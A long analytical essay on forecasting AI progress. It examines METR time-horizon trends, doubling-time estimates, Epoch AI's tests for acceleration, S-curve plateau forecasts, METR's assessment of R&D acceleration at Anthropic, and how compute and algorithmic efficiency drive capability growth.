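Time horizons have a real unit, the minute, but Lewis doubts that minutes measure ability. METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If every minute represented the same gain in ability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need to complete tasks rises exponentially as the tasks get harder for them. Exponential growth in the horizon would then correspond to steady growth in ability.

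This matters for claims such as METR's conclusion, in a November 2026 report on Anthropic, that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (interval 1.3 to 3 times). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this conclusion (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The public evidence centres on ECI-type scores. If a point on that scale now represented half as much ability as it did in 2024, the acceleration would disappear. METR also relied on internal evidence that Anthropic redacted, so its conclusion does not depend on the index alone.

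Nguyen and Fithian's analysis is a partial test of Lewis's argument. They used the results of 26 AIs to infer how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than a straight line did, by all 12 measures they used.

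So, as Lewis would expect, equal distances on METR's chart do not always represent equal gains. But the unevenness mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's inferred ability directly, a simple rescaling made the points match METR's chart almost perfectly. One unit of that ability changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, so it is a consistent unit for measuring how well an AI solves METR's tasks. Lewis objects that any such scale still measures the ability to solve test questions, not capability in general.

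That reply is correct, but it does not refute every forecast. A prediction that by 2028 an AI will complete half of all software tasks that take a human a month requires a stable set of tasks, but it does not require measuring ability in equal units. Lewis's argument is much stronger against a forecaster who infers from a rising time horizon that AI is becoming twice as capable, or that research will go twice as fast.

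### Tidy tasks and real work

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. When AIs had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, these tasks lag by roughly two years. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year, so similar growth rates across domains are not guaranteed.

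Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks, which resembled real work more closely. Those models are now well behind the frontier, but METR says that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

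Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between METR-style horizons and the horizons inside OpenAI and Google, using figures the two companies had published about AI's work there. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80 per cent success. For matching models, the results were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For the most capable model available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

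The larger ratios are weaker evidence because they rely on the figure of 26.7 hours, which was converted from another index and falls in a range where METR does not trust its own measurements. One reply to Naam was that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. Another was that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but this does not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

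A third reply is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which could account for much of the gap. The AI with a two-hour horizon from the earlier example has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, for example because the AI lacked access to a system, it would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall to 7.5 minutes. If 19% were impossible, its 80% horizon would be 1.5 minutes, and if more than 20% were, it would have no 80% horizon. A company still has to deal with those failures, but they are weak evidence of how long a task the AI can handle.

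Measured task length also depends on who is timed. METR times professionals who are new to a project, and Lewis cites a METR finding that its engineers did tasks from their own codebase about ten times faster than such outsiders. If OpenAI and Google measured length by the speed of experienced staff, that alone would reduce the ratios of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

A constant ratio, however large, would not change the growth rate. Naam's more serious challenge to extrapolation is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continued, benchmark growth would be a poor guide to growth in useful work. But four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder tasks, which would hold the measured horizon down.

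### Tasks that need judgement

The tasks that AI companies can check automatically are the easiest to train on. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can confirm success. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. A capability chart built from checkable tasks may therefore measure the abilities that are improving fastest.

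METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising.

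These results count against using the time horizon alone to predict when AI will take over research. They are much less informative about how long that will take, because progress can't be seen in a score of zero, just as it can't in a score of 100. On the hard test in the first example, the models scored 2 per cent or less for three years while their ability rose as fast as ever, and four years later they scored 50 per cent.

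## Estimating the slope and testing for a bend

A forecaster who trusts the test still has to choose how much past data to fit. In January 2026, METR fitted its time horizons over three periods and got three different doubling times. It gave no interval for the shortest period, and the interval in the first row comes from fitting the same trend to its older set of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
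|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | – | 17-fold | 300-fold |

After two years, the fastest rate gives a horizon 23 times as long as the slowest.

People often quote a doubling time without saying which period it covers. Newsroom America, for example, reports that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's figure for the whole series was between six and seven months, and four months roughly fits only the models released since 2023.

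### How the start date sets the slope

The best models hardly improved on METR's tasks between March 2023 and May 2024. On the new suite, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes and GPT-4o about 5 minutes. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 214 minutes. The next table compares straight lines drawn from each of the three earlier models to GPT-5.

| Starting model | Days until GPT-5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
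|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 877 | 5.9 | 148 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 640 | 5.9 | 109 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 451 | 5.4 | 83 days |

The three lines end at the same point and start at nearly the same height, so they differ mainly in how much of the flat stretch they include. A line that starts in 2024 leaves it out. That is right if 2024 began a lasting period of faster growth, but if progress comes in bursts with pauses between them, the line should include the flat stretch, because future pauses will slow growth too.

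Measurement error for the starting model also affects the doubling time. METR's interval for GPT-4o runs from 3 to 10 minutes, which alone puts the last doubling time in the table anywhere from 73 to 102 days.

Few models lie behind any of these fits. Of the 14 models on the new suite, 11 were the best available when they came out. Without the two versions of GPT-4, about nine remain for the line from 2024. If the models scatter independently around a straight line, the slope has this standard error:

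**standard error = scatter ÷ (spread of release dates × √number of models)**

Halving the period halves the spread of release dates, which doubles the error in the estimated slope even if the number of models stays the same. METR (2026) estimates that the usual error on one model's horizon is about a factor of two in each direction. Errors in comparisons between models are a bit smaller, because models tend to do well on the same tasks.

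The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* shows how much fitting a short period can change the estimated doubling time. After METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the newsletter listed METR's doubling times as 183 days for the whole series and 123 days from 2023 (interval 100 to 149). Its own fits gave 100 days since 2024 and 45.5 days for the latest six months. A doubling time of 45.5 days implies 260-fold growth in a year, compared with fourfold growth at 183 days. It is also based on only four doublings. If the estimates for the models at each end could independently be off by one doubling, the true rise could be between 2.6 and 5.4 doublings, and the doubling time between 34 and 70 days.

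Other choices matter less than the start date, which can more than halve the estimated doubling time. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent, or a third of a doubling, and older models' horizons fell by less. By comparison, the trend line has risen by nearly eight doublings since GPT-4. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about human completion times also hardly changes the doubling time.

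Part of the fast growth after 2024 may also come from the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was near the bottom of that stretch. But horizons kept growing quickly above it, doubling about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 that November (320 minutes). The easy stretch therefore doesn't explain all of the steepness of the 2024 line.

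An estimate made before these later models is more moderate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On those figures, progress had sped up by around half without any very large jump.

### Epoch AI's test for a bend

Adding a second line after looking at the chart nearly always improves the fit, so a fairer test is whether a curve fitted to early data predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test in April on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

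Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one allowed the slope to change at a single breakpoint, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. The slope rose continuously in the other five curves. The mildest of these added a slight logarithmic speed-up, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

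For METR's horizons, Epoch AI started with data up to January 2024. It fitted each curve, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in values for the days between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

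Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch AI could not settle on one curve because several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well. When it tested the rankings by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, more than one curve often stayed in contention. Six months is too short to separate the curves. A horizon that keeps growing by four doublings a year will rise by two doublings in six months. If the rate also increases by one doubling a year each year, the horizon will rise by 2.125 doublings. That leaves it only 9 per cent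 higher than steady growth would, a difference far smaller than the measurement error on a single model. After three years, however, the accelerating curve is 23 times as high as the straight one.

The jump also matters for the forecast, because it happens once but a slope continues. A forecaster who fits one straight line through a jump counts part of it as slope. For evenly spaced data with a jump in the middle, the line is too steep by 1.5 times the jump divided by the length of the period. If the true growth rate is two doublings a year and a jump of two doublings falls halfway through a two-year record, the fitted line rises by 3.5 doublings a year.

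This is good evidence that progress on these measures bent upwards in 2024, but it has limits. Epoch AI chose its eight curves in 2026, after the bend was visible, and nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in January 2024 because they did not exist yet. The ECI test ran from June 2024 to April 2026, which is too short for four non-overlapping six-month forecasts. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test only compares steady growth with faster growth and cannot show whether a plateau is near.

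The cause is also less certain than the labels imply. Within a few months, companies let models use more computing power when answering, used more reinforcement learning and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. All three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training. Companies have done less to train models to work under WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools, which may explain why it showed no change. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a bend.

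### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

A slowdown raises a similar problem. The growth rate on an S-curve is k(1 − x ÷ L), where k is the starting rate, x the current level and L the ceiling. The rate has fallen by only a tenth when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and by half when it reaches the inflection point at half the ceiling, where the curve on an ordinary chart stops getting steeper. With a starting doubling time of 131 days, a quantity takes about 14 months to get from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it.

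The level gives just as little warning of a bend. If the early exponential had continued, it would have reached x ÷ (1 − x ÷ L), so the real level falls short of it by the fraction x ÷ L. At a tenth of the ceiling, the shortfall is 10 per cent. At half the ceiling, the real level is still only a factor of two below the exponential, about the usual error on one of METR's horizon estimates. Measuring several models can reveal a smaller shortfall than measuring one, but only if their errors aren't all in the same direction.

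Since the shortfall equals x ÷ L, the ceiling is the current level divided by the shortfall. Suppose the latest model has a horizon of 5 hours. If it lies 10 per cent below the exponential, the implied ceiling is 50 hours. If it lies 1 per cent below, the ceiling is 500 hours, and if it lies on or above the exponential, there is no sign of a ceiling. Ordinary measurement error is wide enough to include all three cases. One reason METR gives for not fitting S-curves to its data is that small differences between models can produce wildly different ceilings. It also says it has seen no slowdown.

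These formulas also imply that a good exponential fit is poor evidence that no ceiling is near. A series at 5 per cent of its ceiling looks almost exactly like one that will never level off, but it has little more than four doublings left.

### The February 2026 plateau forecast

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data anyway, and their forecast is a useful case because new models tested it almost immediately. They used the 15 models that METR had listed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their single S-curve had its inflection point, where an S-curve reaches half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. On its old suite, METR measured 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 for Grok 4, released that July, so the implied ceiling was about 200 minutes.

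The S-curve fitted well, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so a typical miss was about 5 minutes instead of 18. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models account for most of the squared error. A 10 per cent miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds about ten times as much squared error as predicting double the true horizon for the first GPT-4. The fit thus depended on the last few points, where the data give the least evidence about a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they scored all the curves on the data they had used to fit them.

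The preprint omitted Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes on 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the preprint's date. That estimate was above the implied ceiling, although its wide interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the ceiling.

The next releases were much harder to reconcile with the implied ceiling. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 an interval starting at 5.3 hours, or about 320 minutes. METR's change of suite had raised recent models' horizons by up to 55 per cent, but dividing by 1.55 still leaves the lower end just above 200 minutes. Growth was less clear among OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.3-Codex scored 390 minutes and the earlier GPT-5.2 scored 394, but both scores were nearly twice the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten puts the paper first in its list of cases where forecasters expected a trend to flatten too soon.

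That outcome refutes the single S-curve, but Ge and colleagues had a second model, which the February releases hardly tested:

**horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)**

Base ability and reasoning ability follow separate S-curves, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fit puts the inflection point at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. By then, most of the evidence came from a range that METR's suite could not measure reliably.

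The "1 +" in the formula allows the fitted curve to bend upwards on a logarithmic chart. An S-curve bends only downwards on such a chart, and so does any product of S-curves. The paper's theorem concerns a product of this kind, in which growth slows each time another component levels off. The theorem can explain why a series stays roughly straight for a while, but not why it speeds up. The fitted formula can explain a speed-up because reasoning contributes nothing at first and then multiplies a base that is already large.

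Epoch AI's results support this part of the argument. If a separate, steeper line for reasoning models best describes recent progress, then one wave of improvement did take over from another. Extending the combined line assumes that further waves will arrive in time, as new engines did for the airspeed record until 1976. Ge and colleagues say we cannot tell from the data whether they will, and leave that judgment to people who know the technology.

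Their claim that gains in base ability were mostly over looks weaker now. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model family above its Opus models, and scores jumped. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times larger. If so, a bigger base model produced a large gain more than a year after base ability was supposed to have passed its inflection point.

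### Whether progress sped up again in October 2025

The jump at Mythos raised a new version of the question Epoch AI had asked about reasoning models. A larger model could bring forward gains that would have come later anyway, with no lasting change in the slope. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calls this explanation more plausible than a feedback loop in which AI helps Anthropic's researchers make progress three times as fast, but does not rule out the loop.

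*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes METR's investigation of the company, which used interviews with employees and internal data supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR's headline estimate was that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

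The 1.9 figure describes one benchmark index. METR's wider conclusion, that capabilities progress sped up roughly twofold, draws on more evidence but is less precise, and it applies only to what METR calls well-specified tasks.

Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He says that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged slope. The internal models lie on the steeper line, which makes that reading much harder to defend.

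dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to see what else would fit. A jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the points quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them. They are probably versions of the same models, in which case they add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

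The baseline period is also uncertain. Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as the twelve months before October 2025. The choice could change the estimated speedup substantially if progress had already accelerated when reasoning models arrived. For example, if the rate was 1 point a month until September 2024 and 2 points a month for the next 13 months, the average since March 2024 would be 1.7. A new rate of 3.2 would be 1.9 times that average, but only 1.6 times the rate over the last twelve months. A forecaster should also not multiply METR's 1.9 by Epoch AI's two- to threefold increase in slope for reasoning models, because the longer baseline includes months from both sides of the 2024 bend.

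Outsiders cannot check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material. The redacted evidence may support the case more strongly than the public chart does, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain uncertain about it.

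This matters most for the question of what caused the speed-up. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains much of it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI were among the redactions. The cause affects whether the new slope will last. A larger model gives a one-off gain. Help from AI could continue, but Cotra points out that each improvement in algorithms takes more work than the one before, so the help would have to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

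dprkay reads the steeper line on METR's chart as rising 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. If the whole change was a jump, the index should rise by about 15 points over the next year. If there was a jump and the slope also became moderately steeper, it should rise by 25 points, and if METR's line holds, by 29. The last two forecasts differ by about seven weeks of progress. METR's interval for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, which gives a range of 20 to 46 points when applied to the same earlier pace.

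## Examining the inputs: compute and algorithmic efficiency

How long a trend can last depends on what drives it, and changes in the drivers are often visible before the trend itself changes. Companies, for example, order chips and build data centres a year or more before they release the models trained there. Taking production into account added little in Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts, where production mostly kept growing at its old rate. Studying the drivers helps most when one of them is about to speed up or slow down.

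The two main drivers of AI capability are training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Multiplied together, they give effective compute. If a developer doubles the compute and also doubles the efficiency, the new model should perform like one trained with four times the compute and the old methods. In logarithms the two growth rates add up:

**capability growth = k × (compute growth + efficiency growth)**

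Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or 2.14 doublings a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or 2.58 doublings. Together, these make effective compute grow by 4.72 doublings a year. METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, or 2.79 times a year. The capability gained from each doubling of effective compute, k, is therefore 2.79/4.72, or 0.59 doublings of the time horizon.

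If compute growth halves to 1.07 doublings a year, effective compute grows by 3.65 doublings a year and the horizon's doubling time lengthens from 131 days to 169. Capability growth falls by 23 per cent, and after two years the horizon is 20 times its starting length instead of 48 times. If efficiency growth halves instead, the doubling time lengthens to 180 days. Both results assume that k stays constant and, probably wrongly, that a slowdown in one driver does not affect the other.

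### The 2018 compute trend

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the largest training runs since 2012. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI cautioned against being confident that the trend would stop soon.

Later measurements were much lower. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6) and four- to fivefold a year for the largest ones. Over five years, annual growth of 11.5-fold multiplies compute by about 200,000, and annual growth of 4.4-fold multiplies it by about 1,650.

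Training compute is the clearest case of an AI trend that fell back towards a lower rate, but part of the apparent fall came from measurement. Epoch AI's series starts in 2010, so it includes the years OpenAI covered, yet it gives a lower rate. OpenAI had fewer models, and its line ended on AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than most systems of its time. If AlphaGo Zero used ten times as much compute as the underlying trend implied, a line from AlexNet to the corrected endpoint would show compute doubling every 4.2 months instead of every 3.4. The rest of the gap is harder to attribute to measurement. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year, which requires budgets to rise nearly as fast. A company can sustain that while its largest training run costs a few million dollars, but not for long afterwards.

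The case also gives a rough shrinkage weight. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), which is 2.32 doublings a year, compared with 3.53 in OpenAI's trend. A forecaster in 2018 who used Moore's law, at half a doubling a year, as the reference average would have needed to give OpenAI's trend a weight of 0.6 to predict the later rate. One case can't establish a general weight, but 0.6 is far from both 0 and 1.

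### Current growth and its limits

The chips available for training have grown more slowly than the largest training runs.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, 2012–2017 (OpenAI) | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Training compute since 2010 (Epoch AI) | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| Frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| All AI computing capacity since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
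| Largest single data centre since August 2024 (Epoch AI) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |

The figure for all capacity comes from a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*, and the one for data centres from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the total stock of chips 3.3-fold, the run's share of the stock rises by half every year. At that rate, if the largest run now used a tenth of the world's AI compute, the largest run in five and a half years would need all of it. Companies can delay reaching this limit by training for longer, and longer runs have contributed to past growth, as have larger clusters and faster chips. But if a company keeps lengthening its runs, its rivals will eventually overtake a model before it finishes training. Better use of each chip has helped less. In a small sample of 22 models, Epoch AI found that the share of a chip's capacity that developers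 use has risen only about 1.1-fold a year.

The leading developers could also take a larger share of existing AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's total in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Going from 25 to 50 per cent would double their compute once, which equals less than six months of growth at the 4.4-fold rate. They also need chips to serve their customers, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

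A new data centre needs chips, the packaging that joins each chip to its memory, the memory itself, electricity and finance. The scarcest of these limits how fast capacity can grow, so a forecaster should identify it rather than average across them all. Power demand can approach a limit quickly. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that one-gigawatt campuses, each serving a single AI company, would be complete in 2026. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If capacity at the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year while chips do 40 per cent more work per watt each year, the site's power demand grows 2.3-fold a year, from one gigawatt to about 13 in three years. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, which reduces the power needed at each site but not the total.

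The same arithmetic applies to money. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, with better hardware contributing less. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and each dollar buys 40 per cent more computing every year. Sustaining 4.4-fold annual growth in compute would then require a $31 billion run after three years and a run of about $300 billion after five. Revenue might pay for the $31 billion run, but the larger one would need investors to spend more on one model than most governments spend in a year.

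Some forecasters expected a slowdown before these limits arrived. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* guessed that compute growth would fall from 4.5-fold a year to about 3.5-fold, or possibly much lower. One reason it gave was that, apart from xAI's Grok 3, companies had released and kept in service almost no models trained with much more compute than GPT-4.

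### Claude models below the trend

New information from Anthropic supports that suspicion. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in its account of the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that many of the models used far fewer than 10²⁶.

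Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the published trend of fivefold growth per year, the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026, roughly 50 times the ceiling Kaplan gave for most Claude models. Epoch AI had also extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027.

Kaplan's statement does not refute either projection outright. It covers most Claude models, and the largest may be exceptions. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, but according to a reply there, the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still exceed it. Other developers may also have used more.

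The statement does weaken the published trend as a guide to capability. Developers of closed models seldom disclose their compute, so the recent figures are outsiders' estimates, which at least one leading company says were too high. Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a great deal of it for experiments and for generating training data. A forecast based on the size of the final training run omits that compute.

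Overestimating compute also leads to underestimating efficiency. Suppose outsiders estimate that a model used 4 × 10²⁶ operations when it used 10²⁶. If they are measuring progress over two years, this fourfold error means that the true yearly factor of efficiency improvement is twice their estimate.

### How researchers infer efficiency

Researchers must estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They choose a level of performance, find an earlier and a later model that both reach it, and divide the earlier model's compute by the later one's. If a 2023 model needed 10²⁵ operations and a 2025 model matches it with 2.8 × 10²³, efficiency has risen about 36-fold in two years, or sixfold a year.

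*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's older estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025. A study that used the prices of open models found about threefold. Over three years, Epoch AI's estimate compounds to about a 23-fold gain, while the sixfold annual gain from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compounds to 216-fold.

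Anson Ho, that paper's first author, is sceptical of all such estimates, including those in Ho's own papers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reports that the error bars of published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers draw a line through the models that reached a given score with less and less compute, but there are so few of these models that the method has produced gains as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and time. Ho did this in an earlier paper, assuming that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that removing this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

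A basic statistical problem lies behind much of this uncertainty. Suppose a score depends on both compute and the date:

**score = a × log(compute) + b × time**

If compute grows at a steady rate, log(compute) rises by a fixed amount g each year, and the score rises by ag + b a year, where a is the gain per unit of log(compute) and b is the yearly gain from algorithmic efficiency. Past scores then let us estimate only this sum, not a and b separately. A forecaster who attributes most of the progress to compute and one who attributes most of it to efficiency will fit the past equally well, but their forecasts will differ once compute growth slows.

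To separate the effects of compute and algorithmic efficiency, researchers need later models trained with little compute or early models trained with a lot. Ho compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but scored far better on MMLU. This implies that algorithmic efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. The comparison is useful, but it covers only one benchmark, and developers had years to improve on it.

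### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, a second difficulty that even perfect data on compute and dates would not remove. The best direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho describes in detail. The researchers trained a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6.

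Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the total gain from all the innovations in the study exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas could therefore be a few old ideas whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. The extrapolation is long, since no experiment went above 10¹⁸ operations. The study's yearly gain of 2.23-fold is also well below Ho's best guess. Gundlach, the lead author, points out that the study covers innovations from 2012 to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

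Small-scale experiments on newer methods fit this picture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public text collection from each year, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times per year, which is far slower than most estimates for large models. The experiment left out methods that companies keep secret and later stages of training, which may explain part of the gap. Patel and Han also think new designs mainly helped by preventing failures that occur only in big models, which made larger runs possible. But better data might matter less for large models, which have room to learn from text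 of mixed quality.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, also links algorithmic efficiency to compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the compute. In the data this counts as a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain, but it was possible only because someone had already used the compute to train the teacher.

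If efficiency gains depend on growing compute, a slowdown in compute slows progress more than the opening example suggested. The next table repeats that example, in which compute growth halves, but varies the share of efficiency growth that halves with it.

| Share of efficiency growth that depends on compute growth | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 169 days | 20-fold |
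| Half | 206 days | 12-fold |
| All | 262 days | 7-fold |

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the share of measured algorithmic gains that depends on greater compute is probably small. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it had tested the new methods with 2025's compute, it would have found a 2.5-fold gain. This bias is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. It is much larger when researchers compare designs from different decades, as the LSTM experiment did.

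Davidson's reasoning is sound for progress measured over a year or less, but it assumes that companies would have found the same methods without the larger runs. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports research suggesting that they would not have, because the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. A forecaster who expects chip supply to slow should therefore use the middle row of the table before the first.

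### Pretraining loss as a second measure

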